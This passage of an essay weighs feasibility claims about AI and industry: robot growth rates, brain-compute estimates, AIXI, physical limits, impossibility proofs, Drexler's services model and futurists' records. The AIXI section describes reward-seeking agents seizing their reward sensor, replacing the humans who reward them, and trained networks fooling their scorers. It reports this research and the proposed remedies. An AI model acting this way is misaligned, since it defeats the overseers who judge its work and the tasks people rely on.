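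Forethought looks to biology for an upper bound on how fast robots could double in number. Some bacteria double in hours, but they may be too simple to build complex machines. Fruit flies have brains, and in ideal conditions their populations can double in days. Rats, a more cautious comparison, take about six weeks. Forethought concludes that "days or weeks" is a reasonable upper bound.

But animals don't set an upper limit on how fast machines could replicate, any more than on how well robots could run. Epoch AI also considers the flies weak evidence, because each side can pick the comparison that suits it. Someone arguing for slower growth could choose humans, the only animals that have built an industrial economy, whose population takes about twenty years to double even when growing very fast.

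The flies also have an advantage because they eat fruit, so plants have already captured the sunlight and made most of the complicated molecules the flies need. In NASA's terms, they live almost entirely on vitamins. Algae are a fairer comparison, since they grow from sunlight, water, air and a few minerals, and the fastest double every couple of hours. But as Binder points out, algae can't generate electricity, form large solid structures or send energy over long distances. His calculation is better evidence about industry than any of these organisms, because it includes power lines and smelters.

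### From possible to likely

Fin Moorhouse of Forethought interviewed Binder about the series in July 2026. An Effective Altruism Forum user reposted Moorhouse's announcement of the interview, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), and added that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". This is a fair description of the calculations, which assume that robots can do all the work and that somebody wants to build as many factories as possible. Binder's magazine essay, which the user had also read, does argue that an explosion is likely once AI can do people's cognitive work.

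Much of that argument is about competition. Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output to avoid falling behind, because a two-year lead means four times the production in an economy that doubles every year. He thinks slow adoption would delay growth by a few years at most. If people still had to do one task in twenty, he says, the workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, so production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short.

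At one doubling a year, twentyfold growth takes a little over four years. After that, the remaining task limits further growth unless someone has automated it, which Binder thinks would probably have happened by then. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti are less optimistic about such "weak links". In their model, automation makes growth accelerate, but remarkably slowly, because the tasks that people still do limit total output even after machines have taken over most of the others. Jones and Tonetti model the whole economy, whereas Binder counts only physical production and accepts that services such as babysitting may stay expensive. They disagree directly only if some of the tasks that resist automation are in mines, factories or construction.

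Binder puts the case more strongly in Part 1 of the series, saying that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, which is a claim about technology rather than economics. That leaves out economists who think full automation is possible but expect voters or governments to restrict it.

Binder replies that a ban would be very hard to maintain. A state or country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than its neighbours, an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, and sooner or later "someone would say yes". This is plausible for robots made from ordinary motors and metal. But if everyone needs advanced chips that only a few countries can make, those countries could slow everyone else down by agreeing not to sell them. The supply of chips therefore affects both his political argument and his estimate of how fast an automated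 economy could grow.

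## What can be said about the best achievable AI?

Binder's growth rates hold only if AI can do every job in mines and factories and on building sites. Tsiolkovsky could calculate the speed of a rocket, but nobody can yet calculate how capable AI could become. Researchers have argued instead from the brain, from mathematics and from the physics of computer chips, and these arguments establish very different things.

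### How much computing a brain needs

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level thinking is possible on that much power. Like the example of the running animals, this doesn't show what engineers could do with the parts they have.

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy asked how fast a computer would need to be to perform any cognitive task a brain can perform. An answer would connect the brain with hardware that engineers already have. Carlsmith measures speed in floating point operations (FLOP) per second, where one FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered several methods.

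The method he trusts most is to count signals between cells. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, joined by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. If each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, then 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. If modeling the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

Another method starts with a job that computers already do and scales its computation up to the whole brain. A network that recognises ten pictures a second needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP per second. In his middle estimate, Carlsmith assumes that fully human-level recognition would take 100 times as much and that this job occupies between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the brain, though he calls these assumptions "very made-up". This gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for the whole brain.

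| Method | Estimate for the whole brain (FLOP per second) |
|---|---|
| Count signals between cells | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Scale up a simple model of the retina | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Scale up neural networks that predict retinal cells | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Scale up image recognition | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Compare communication in brains and supercomputers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Most that an ideal 20-watt computer could do | 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²¹ |

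The last row comes from Landauer's principle, which sets the least energy needed to erase one bit of information. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 20 watts is enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. With that power, an ordinary computer that erased eight bits per operation could perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and one with today's multiplying circuits could perform only about 10¹⁹.

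This is not a strict upper bound on the computing power needed to match a brain. The brain may not work by operations that resemble FLOP, and in theory a machine can do long computations while erasing very few bits. So an ordinary computer might need more than 10²¹ operations to do what the brain does in a second. Carlsmith thinks this is unlikely, partly because several experts were confident that it doesn't happen.

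Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's performance, and that there is an under 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. These figures are lower than most estimates for whole brain emulation, partly because a computer may match the brain's performance without copying its cells in detail. In a shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, Carlsmith (2020) compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge. The count shows how many bricks are enough to bridge that river, but a better designer might need far fewer.

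Today's chips perform about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, so 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would take about 100 watts. The top of Carlsmith's preferred range, 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, would take about 10 kilowatts. Either is easy to supply. If he is roughly right, engineers mainly lack the software, which he warns may be very hard to create. A real machine would also need enough memory and fast enough connections to it.

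### Turning the brain estimate into a date

Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had earlier published forecasts based on when computers would match the brain's speed. Both recognised that a fast computer does nothing without software. In 2020 Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his analysis in a forecast that also included the computing needed for training, the process that produces the software in machine learning.

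Training takes far more computation than running the finished system. Carlsmith cites an image recogniser that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a person would use about 10²⁴ FLOP over 30 years, which is about a billion seconds. A machine may need less than that to learn the same things, or much more.

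An example with invented numbers shows how a forecaster gets from such figures to a date. Suppose that training a system to do most human work takes 10³⁰ FLOP, that a dollar buys 10¹⁸ FLOP, and that the largest project can spend a billion dollars. That project can afford 10²⁷ FLOP, so it needs a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings. If cheaper chips, better training methods and bigger budgets together double what a project can achieve every year, the system is ten years away, or twenty if each doubling takes two years.

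The forecaster has therefore assumed how fast chips and training methods will improve and how much somebody will spend, none of which follows from facts about neurons. The forecast also depends on training of that size producing the desired abilities. Carlsmith calls the question of which training leads to which abilities "knotty" and doesn't assume an answer.

Even the part that comes from neuroscience is very uncertain. Carlsmith's preferred range covers a factor of 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If the training requirement rises in proportion and the compute available for training doubles every year, two forecasters who agree about everything else but choose opposite ends of his range will give dates about 13 years apart.

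### An agent with unlimited computing power

AIXI is a mathematical description of an agent that has unlimited computing power and tries to collect as much reward as possible. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised it. At each step, the agent chooses an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward.

The agent starts with no knowledge of its surroundings. It considers every computer program that could have produced what it has observed so far, and treats each as a possible description of the universe. A program that is L bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so simpler descriptions count for more. The agent works out how much reward each course of action would bring under each program, averages these rewards using the weights, and chooses the course of action with the highest average.

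Suppose a light has gone on and off ten times. A 20-bit program that makes it alternate forever fits these observations, and so does a 35-bit program that stops after the tenth time. The shorter program gets 2¹⁵ (about 33,000) times as much weight, so the agent expects the light to come on again.

No computer, however fast, could run AIXI. Some programs run forever without producing any output, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all of them. An agent that had to evaluate every program could wait forever before choosing its first action.

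Muehlhauser and Hibbard therefore exclude AIXI itself from exploratory engineering. They study related agents in environments that contain only a finite amount of information. A large enough computer could run these agents in principle. One rough approximation of AIXI plays Pac-Man.

The main example is an agent that takes control of its own reward. A robot might get one point whenever a sensor reports a properly packed box. If it packs nine boxes out of ten properly, it earns about 900 points in 1,000 attempts. If it could take over the sensor in the time of 50 attempts and make it report success for the remaining 950, it would earn 950 points. A robot that maximises its reward would therefore take over the sensor and stop packing boxes.

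In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau showed that several kinds of AIXI-like agent would do this. Muehlhauser and Hibbard compare these agents with rats in 1950s experiments that, instead of eating, repeatedly pressed a lever to stimulate the reward circuits in their brains. Daniel Dewey reached the related conclusion that an agent that gets its rewards from people will try to replace them with something that gives rewards more reliably.

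The same researchers also proposed remedies. Hibbard showed that an agent can avoid the problem if it judges outcomes by its internal model of the world, as long as it starts with some knowledge of that world. The packing robot would then count the boxes it expects to be packed, which would be none after it took over the sensor. Dewey proposed agents that have to learn what people value, though their designers must first specify what counts as evidence of those values.

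### Do trained networks behave like ideal agents?

The packing robot is defined to always choose the action it calculates will bring the most reward. In reinforcement learning, engineers train a neural network without building in that rule. They let the network act, score the results, and adjust it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. They can stop scoring once training is over, and the network will go on acting as before.

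Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that reinforcement learning systems do not seek the rewards used to train them. A network trained to pack boxes may have learned only to pack boxes. But he also says that such systems could still be dangerous. If a network happened to find a way to fool the sensor used to score it during training, each success would earn a high score, and training would make the trick more likely.

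The results about ideal agents therefore apply only to networks that choose actions roughly as those agents do, and the training method alone doesn't show whether a network does so. Muehlhauser and Hibbard acknowledge that AIXI may never lead to a useful design. They compare their work with Butler Lampson's 1973 paper on how a program might leak the data it handles, which identified a problem for computer security researchers to work on. Engineers can similarly treat the result about seized rewards as a reason to test their networks for that failure.

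We can also learn little from AIXI about how capable a real AI system could be. AIXI is the best possible agent on average across all possible universes, with simpler universes counting more. An agent built for chess could beat it at chess, at least until AIXI had worked out the rules. Engineers can't use the gap between a real machine and AIXI as a guide, the way they used Shannon's limit, because no one can compute AIXI's score on a practical task.

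### How far software and chips could improve

Physics gives firmer limits on the resources available to AI. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates these limits in terms of effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power with how well the software uses it. If a new method trains an equally good system with a tenth of the operations, effective compute rises tenfold.

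| Source of improvement | Room for improvement | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 10¹² times | Comparison with human learning, plus judgement |
| Chip technology | About 200 times with current kinds of chip, 10⁶ at Landauer's limit | Engineering estimate, then a physical law |
| Chip production on Earth | About 10⁵ times | Available sunlight and AI's share of electricity |
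| Chip production with all the sun's energy | About 10¹⁴ times | The same, extended to space |

For software, Forethought assumed that a person uses 10²⁴ FLOP in a lifetime of learning and that GPT-6, which did not exist in March 2025, would need 10²⁹. If each operation is equally useful in both, people learn 10⁵ times more efficiently than GPT-6 would. Forethought then multiplied this by another 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ because people are far from ideal learners. They spend little of their time on focused study, and their brains are limited by biology. The resulting range for the possible efficiency gain is 10⁹ to 10¹⁵, with a midpoint of 10¹².

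The chip calculation is simpler. Landauer's principle allows about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule at room temperature. At ten erasures per operation, an ideal chip could do 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, 3 million times today's 10¹³.

Forethought estimated that AI chips used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity. That share might rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth might multiply the energy that people capture by another factor of 3,000, so the energy available to AI chips might grow 300,000-fold in all.

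Software improvements alone could raise effective compute by a factor of about 10¹². Better chips would bring the total to 10¹⁸, and more chips would bring it to 10²³, or to 10³² if they used all the energy the sun gives off.

The totals are less exact than they look. Forethought rounded 3 million down to 10⁶ and 300,000 down to 10⁵, which together lose a factor of about ten. But its solar figure seems high. Binder estimates that panels on all the Earth's land would produce 6,000 terawatts, only about 330 times the world's current energy use. The gap between the two solar figures almost exactly cancels the loss from rounding.

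Forethought calls the work a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions. It deliberately left out human constraints such as regulation, and it warns that diminishing returns could slow progress long before any physical limit. The limits could also be higher, since Landauer's principle applies only to computing that erases information, which reversible computing avoids.

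The table's figure at Landauer's limit comes closest to an upper bound of the kind Shannon derived, because it applies to every ordinary chip that erases about ten bits per operation. The software figure is the middle of a range whose ends differ by a factor of a million, not a bound. Nobody has shown that a training method could be 10¹² times better, or that none could be better still.

Even if we knew the exact limits on effective compute, we would not know what AI could do with it, which is the more interesting question. For example, we could know that AI could have 10²³ times as much effective compute without knowing whether it could cure Alzheimer's disease, or what else it could do that people can't.

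### A claimed proof that learning can't work

Some researchers think human-level AI is impossible, at least in practice. The most precise version of this claim is a mathematical argument by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that the mind may be a kind of computation, but deny that anyone could produce a human-like mind in a realistic amount of time by training a system on examples of human behaviour.

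In one thought experiment, an engineer called Dr. Ingenia has much better conditions than any real engineer. The data pair situations with the ways people behave in them, and contain no errors. The engineer can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The finished program needs to choose human-like behaviour only slightly more often than chance would, and the method is allowed to fail most of the time.

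Van Rooij and colleagues claim that the task is still intractable, meaning that the time it takes grows explosively as situations become more complex. For example, if every extra bit in the description of a situation doubled the work, a 100-bit situation would take about 10³⁰ steps.

Their proof relies on another problem that computer scientists already consider intractable. In this problem, a source produces yes-or-no questions. Either some short, fast program predicts every answer perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which is true. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved this task NP-hard, and nearly all computer scientists believe NP-hard problems have no fast general solution.

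Now suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could feed it the questions and answers as if they were situations and behaviours, then test the resulting program on new questions. If the program did better than chance, a perfect program must exist. If repeated attempts all failed, one almost certainly doesn't. The method would solve Hirahara's problem quickly, which is supposed to be impossible, so no such method can exist.

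Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be much like a human mind. They call systems that seem human-like "decoys" and say more rigorous tests would expose them.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out a flaw in the proof. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) The proof needs a learning method that works on any source of data that a computer can sample efficiently. Some of these sources scramble their answers with cryptographic functions, so nobody could hope to learn them. But Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, which is highly structured. For example, people who play chess mostly follow the rules. A method could learn human behaviour well but fail on Hirahara's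 questions, and then the proof would not reach a contradiction.

Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out things people have already done. If the data came from ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, the same steps would imply that no one could train a computer to recognise the pictures, but researchers did that in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

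Van Rooij and colleagues made the task easier than it is in real life in several ways, such as by supplying perfect data, but they also made it harder by requiring success on every kind of source. They could answer that the real task must be at least as hard as theirs, but they haven't shown that this extra requirement makes no difference. Their theorem gives an upper bound on what learning methods can do across all sources, and they have applied it to a method that faces only one.

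To repair the proof, someone would need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour and would have to allow for inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that make a learner good at learning some patterns and bad at learning others. Children learn to behave like people from limited data, so at least one kind of learner has suitable biases, although evolution took a very long time to produce them.

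Some limits apply to every AI system. None can learn to read messages encrypted with a one-time pad, a secret random key as long as the message and used only once, because the encrypted text contains no information about the message's content. But people can't do this either, so the limit is no obstacle to human-level AI.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human-like AI is learnable. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved human-like AI is inevitable, and their criticism of the AI industry is fair on that point.

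*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) defends a different impossibility claim, that mathematics can't adequately model the systems engineers would have to model to produce AGI. One reply is that brains are physical systems, and computers can in principle simulate anything physical. Another is that engineers may not need a model of the brain. Even if nobody can write adequate equations for it, the conclusion that AGI is impossible follows only if no machine that works differently could have the same abilities.

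### Many services instead of one agent

*The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), a set of slides for a January 2019 workshop, proposes that advanced AI could take the form of many services. Many other discussions assume a single agent that has its own goals and can do anything. Drexler starts from the fact that AI systems come out of research and development, which consists of tasks. AI can automate tasks, so it can increasingly automate the development of AI too. People could then ask for a new service whenever they needed one, until services covered every task they wanted done.

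Suppose a hospital needs a system to read a new kind of scan. One service would write the specification, a second would gather examples, and others would train and test the system. Doctors would approve the result, which would only read scans. Together, the services would be as versatile as a general agent, because they could always develop whatever was missing. In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler described agents as useful products of this process but not central to it.

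This is a feasibility claim about how people could organise AI, although Drexler calls his account mostly descriptive and partly prescriptive. He also acknowledges ample risks, such as the services helping someone build a dangerous agent, and says researchers need to study how to stop agent-like behaviour from emerging among the services.

*Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), whose author had discussed the model with Drexler several times, calls the ideas important but is sceptical of many of the conclusions. Drexler argues that general agents offer no compelling value beyond what services provide. A common objection is that someone who wants to get rich might well prefer to tell a single agent to make money, with little supervision, than to manage hundreds of services. This is a good reason to expect people to build general agents, but it doesn't show that services couldn't do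 the same work.

A stronger objection to the feasibility claim is that large jobs don't divide neatly. Running a hospital involves thousands of tasks that affect one another, and somebody has to notice when two services that work well separately cause trouble together. If people do all of this, they may slow the work down. If an AI system does it, with authority over all the other services, it starts to resemble the general agent that Drexler wanted to avoid. He argues that people can guide and monitor the work without slowing progress, but nobody has tested this on the scale he has in mind.

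A month after *Reframing Superintelligence* appeared, OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. Its successors can translate, write programs and answer medical questions without a separate system for each task. Drexler had already argued that a system with broad knowledge can still work on one limited task, so a general model could be a component of his services. But he can't assume that developers will build specialised systems just because tasks differ.

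### Why there is no rocket equation for AI

Tsiolkovsky could calculate a rocket's speed before anyone had built one, because Newton's mechanics had already passed two centuries of tests. An AI developer can specify a network's size, training data and computing power, but has no tested theory for predicting whether the trained network will be able to draft a sound contract or find a mistake in a proof.

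Researchers have found that a language model's errors in predicting text fall smoothly and fairly predictably as developers use more data and computing power. These patterns, known as scaling laws, come from past measurements and don't follow from any deeper theory. They also describe prediction errors rather than abilities, and nobody can reliably tell which new abilities a given fall in errors will bring.

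Without such a theory, an AI engineer can't use a design on paper to establish a lower bound on what AI can do, the way a rocket engineer can for speed. Somebody has to train the system and test it, and the best score so far is a lower bound.

People often mistake a low score for an upper bound. In July 2025 Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 very hard mathematics problems, and the best AI system solved about 5 per cent of them. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43, according to the technology outlet QbitAI.

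The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had meanwhile dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, and a system gets no credit for a correct answer if the answer key is wrong. But the corrections can't explain most of the increase. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a system that scored 5 per cent overall would have solved only about 9 per cent of the rest.

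The 5 per cent score accurately measured the systems that existed in July 2025. To show that it was also a limit on later systems, someone would have needed an argument that covered all of them, like Shannon's for codes, and nobody had one. A description of GPT-6 Astra's design would not have been enough to work out that it would solve nearly all the problems. The new score is also a lower bound, and we can infer little from it about how much harder a problem the system could solve, because the test has almost no unsolved problems left.

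## How have past claims of possibility and impossibility turned out?

A mathematics test quickly shows what an AI system can do, but most claims about what people could build take decades to settle, and many are never tested. The historical record is therefore hard to interpret, even for claims published with all their calculations.

One working machine proves a feasibility claim true and an impossibility claim false, while a failed attempt settles neither claim. Over the years, the claims that get settled therefore tend to be settled in favor of feasibility. Someone could easily fill a book with machines that experts wrongly called impossible, but the book wouldn't show how often experts are wrong when they call a machine impossible.

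Suppose engineers make 100 feasibility claims, of which 60 are true. Investors pick 20 at random, and every true one they try works, so they end up with about 12 machines. Someone who looks only at the machines will conclude that feasibility claims are always right, while counting every claim that didn't lead to a machine as a mistake would give a success rate of about 12 per cent.

### Four marks instead of one

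A fairer method is to mark each claim separately on its physics (whether it breaks a known law), its design, how people would build and pay for the thing, and any date given. A claim can do well on one and badly on another, and "untested" is an acceptable mark.

| Claim | Physics | Design | Path | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babbage's engine, 1834 | Sound | Incomplete | Neglected for a century | None |
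| Tsiolkovsky's rocket, 1903 | Sound | Incomplete | Found by others | None |
| Clarke's relay satellites, 1945 | Sound | Crewed version never tried | Found by others | Wrong, about 30 years too late |
| ERDA's fusion plan, 1976 | Sound | Probably too small | Never funded | Untested |
| *Nanosystems*, 1992 | No known error | Disputed | First steps only | None |
| Dalrymple's worm emulation, 2011 | Sound | Unfinished | Abandoned | Wrong |

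These cases can't show how often feasibility claims succeed, because they are all well known. But the marks distinguish failures that a single verdict would lump together. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, likewise sort predictions by type before judging them.

In 1955 four researchers, including Claude Shannon, made a claim about what a given amount of effort could achieve, and people came close to testing it. The researchers proposed that ten scientists spend two months at Dartmouth College working on machines that could use language, form concepts and improve themselves. They expected a significant advance on at least one of these problems in that time. The scientists came in 1956, though few stayed for the whole two months, and most of the problems took researchers another half-century or more. The goals were physically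 possible, but the proposal greatly underestimated the effort they would take.

### O'Neill's colonies

In 1969 Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist, asked his best students whether a planet's surface is the right place for an expanding technological civilisation. He came to favour settlements in open space, because lifting people and materials off even a small planet takes a lot of energy. In *California Dreamin'*, a history of technological enthusiasts, McCray writes that earlier visionaries had only described such settlements, whereas O'Neill worked out detailed designs.

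In *The Colonization of Space* (1974), O'Neill proposed hollow cylinders that spin so that people can walk on the inside wall. The first would be 200 metres across and hold 10,000 people, and the largest would be 6.4 kilometres across. To imitate the Earth's gravity, a cylinder of radius r has to turn once every

T = 2π√(r/g)

which is 20 seconds for the small cylinder and 114 seconds for the large one. The wall must also be strong enough not to fly apart. If it carries only its own weight, the stress in it is ρgr, where ρ is the density of the material. The thickness drops out, since a thicker wall is stronger but also heavier. For a steel wall in the largest cylinder, the stress comes to about 250 megapascals, and strong steel cable can carry more than 1,500. Air and soil add to the load, but a designer could handle them with more steel and wouldn't need an unknown material.

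Other parts of the design were less certain. Turning once every 20 seconds would probably make many people sick. In the summer of 1975, O'Neill and thirty others worked on the problem at Stanford and a nearby NASA centre, and chose a ring 1.8 kilometres across that turns once a minute. Nobody knew whether a sealed colony could keep its air and food supply in balance. In 1991, eight people shut themselves in Biosphere 2, a giant greenhouse in Arizona. The oxygen fell from 21 per cent to about 14, and the managers had to pump in more.

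The path depended on the price of launching material from Earth. O'Neill put the first colony at about $30 billion, not much more than the $25 billion Apollo had cost. According to McCray, this estimate rested on several optimistic assumptions, including NASA's cost projections. NASA was then promising that its Space Shuttle would carry 29.5 tonnes for $10.5 million a flight, or about $360 a kilogram. O'Neill wanted to mine the Moon for 98 per cent of the colony's mass, which left about 10,000 tonnes to come from Earth. At NASA's price, getting that much into low orbit would have cost $3.6 billion.

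Over its lifetime the Shuttle cost about $1.5 billion a flight, more than 25 times the promised figure after inflation. At that rate the same cargo would have cost about $90 billion, three times O'Neill's estimate for the whole colony. Launching it all would have taken some 340 flights, but the Shuttle made 135 in thirty years. O'Neill hoped for larger rockets based on the Shuttle, but nobody had built one by the time he died in 1992.

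NASA's price was possible, though not with the Shuttle. By 2018 SpaceX was advertising its Falcon Heavy rocket at close to $360 a kilogram in early-1970s dollars. People still haven't started on a colony, so launch costs can't have been the only obstacle. Nobody has mined the Moon, and nobody is buying solar power beamed to Earth by satellites, which was O'Neill's main plan for earning the money back.

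O'Neill's claims about the physics and structure of space colonies have held up well. Whether the life support would work is still an open question, and his proposed path to building the colonies failed because of cost. He gave 1988 as the earliest date for the first colony. Missing that date doesn't show that it was too early, but it was a poor guide to what happened.

### Newcomb on flying machines

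Simon Newcomb, one of the most eminent American astronomers of his day, wrote in *McClure's Magazine* in 1901 that a flying vehicle able to carry even one person at will would require "some new metal or some new force". On 22 October 1903, in *The Outlook for the Flying Machine*, he repeated that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could make long-distance flight practical, and the Wright brothers flew eight weeks later.

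Newcomb's main argument was about size. If an inventor doubles every dimension of a flying machine, it weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing area, so each square metre of wing has to hold up twice the weight. He concluded that large machines were at a severe disadvantage, and joked that the first successful flyer would be the work of a watchmaker and carry nothing heavier than an insect.

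The geometry is correct, but size is a smaller obstacle than it suggests, because lift grows with the square of speed. A machine k times as large in every dimension can stay up by flying √k times as fast, which takes √k times as much power per kilogram. A wandering albatross weighs about 9 kilograms, and the Wrights' aeroplane with its pilot weighed about 340. An albatross enlarged to that weight would be 3.4 times as long and would need about 1.8 times as much power per kilogram. That much power is hard to get from muscle, but a petrol engine can supply it.

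The Wrights also didn't have to enlarge a bird. They stretched cloth over two long, wire-braced wings with a total area of 47 square metres, nearly 80 times the albatross's, so each square metre carried about half the load that it does on the bird. Newcomb had considered steam and electricity for power, but the Wrights built a petrol engine of about 9 kilowatts. The metals and fuel were already known in 1901.

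Newcomb's second objection was that an aeroplane stays up only while it moves. He wrote that if it stopped, it would fall as a dead mass, and he saw no way for the pilot to land without wrecking it. The Wrights landed while still moving, gliding down and sliding along the sand, which they had practised hundreds of times without an engine.

Newcomb made a narrower claim than people remember. He thought the twentieth century might well discover forces that would carry people between continents faster than any bird. He also had a recent failure to point to. Two weeks before his 1903 article, a large aeroplane by Samuel Langley, paid for partly by the US War Department, had fallen straight into the Potomac River. The Wrights' best flight that December lasted 59 seconds, but by October 1905 they had flown 39 kilometres without any new metal or force.

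Doubters in other fields have made the same sort of mistake. In 1995 Clifford Stoll, an astrophysicist and computer security expert, argued that shopping on the internet was fundamentally misconceived. He said buyers needed to touch the goods and had no reliable way to pay. Quartz notes that Amazon opened its online bookshop in July of that year. Stoll was right about payment, but engineers could build a reliable system, and few people need to handle a book before they buy it.

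### Failures of nerve and of imagination

Clarke used Newcomb as an example in *Profiles of the Future* (1962), where he divided mistaken doubt into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, the doubter has all the relevant facts but can't accept the conclusion they support. In a failure of imagination, the doubter reasons well from the known facts but doesn't allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered.

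Another of Clarke's examples of a failure of nerve is a 1926 calculation by the chemist A. W. Bickerton. Escaping from the Earth takes about 15,000 calories per gram, while a gram of nitroglycerine releases less than 1,500. Bickerton concluded that the explosive could not lift even itself to the Moon. But a rocket burns most of its propellant near the Earth, so it doesn't have to carry all of it to the Moon. Tsiolkovsky's equation, by then 23 years old, accounts for this loss of mass.

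In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people would never learn what the stars are made of, because he could not imagine a way to find out without fetching a sample. About 25 years later, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that each element produces its own pattern of lines in light, so astronomers could identify elements in the sun by studying its light.

The distinction is useful because the two failures have different remedies. Anyone can correct a failure of nerve by redoing the arithmetic and asking whether a designer has to accept its assumptions. For a failure of imagination, the best a doubter can do is word the claim carefully, as in "Nobody can do this by taking samples", which would still be true.

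The distinction is harder to apply to real people, though. Clarke treats Newcomb as someone who had the facts, but the Wrights had not published their 1901 wind-tunnel measurements of wings. The distinction is also one-sided, since Clarke applied it to doubters who turned out to be wrong. Plenty of doubters were right, including those who dismissed perpetual motion, and Clarke's scheme has no name for errors like O'Neill's trust in NASA's prices.

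### How accurate futurists have been

Reviews of futurists mostly count forecasts, so they don't directly measure feasibility claims. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky asked the consultancy Arb Research to score the nonfiction of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. Arb's scoring is useful here because it separated predictions about what technology could do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture. The second column of figures is Arb's totals minus the first group.

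| Writer | Right about technology alone | Right about technology with economy or culture |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

All three did better when they kept to technology. This agrees with *Futurism's Track Record*, a post that reports its author's impression from reading many old predictions, not the results of a survey. The impression was that futurists are fairly good at judging what is feasible, too optimistic about timing and poor at predicting social effects. Arb's figures also have problems. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually filled one in from the writer's average, and the table leaves out every prediction that Arb found ambiguous.

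A percentage also means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. Heinlein got credit for predicting that nobody would invent time travel. Of the predictions Arb rated as difficult, Heinlein got 1 of 17 right, Asimov 10 of 21, and Clarke 14 of 24. Karnofsky calls the overall record fine, but he says he wants readers to take long-range arguments about AI seriously, so he has a reason to be generous.

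A software engineer's review of futurists from Wikipedia's list was much harsher. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3 per cent, and none of the others did well. O'Neill was also on the list, and very few of his predictions that were old enough to judge had come true. The forecasters who did best, most of them from the software industry, knew one field deeply and had a record of learning from their errors.

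Estimates of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's accuracy depend heavily on who grades his predictions. Admirers credit him with 86 per cent, but an engineer who checked the list of predictions behind that figure got 7 per cent. In the reviews that Karnofsky summarises, about as many of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 were true as false, but for 2019 the false ones outnumbered the true by almost three to one. One commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, who had graded an earlier batch, thought Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software. Live captions and translation apps for ordinary conversation had come true only in the last few years, and the commenter doubted that anyone could have predicted them in 1999 just by extending trends.

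In *The Year 2000* (1967), Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought would probably arrive by the end of the century. A panel assembled by the researcher Richard Albright judged about 45 per cent of these forecasts correct. The figure was about 80 per cent in computing and communications, probably because the forecasters could extrapolate from steady trends in those fields.

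### Do wrong dates count against sound physics?

In 1995, Drexler also joined Nick Szabo and five other Extropians, members of a group of technological optimists, in estimating when various technologies would arrive, including indefinite lifespans and machines that eat asteroids and reproduce. Maxwell Tabarrok reviewed the results in an essay he announced in *A Double Feature on The Extropians* (2023). A reader of that review reports that Drexler came last of the seven, and that he expected complete assemblers by 2026, along with uploaded minds, the revival of people frozen after death and a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system.

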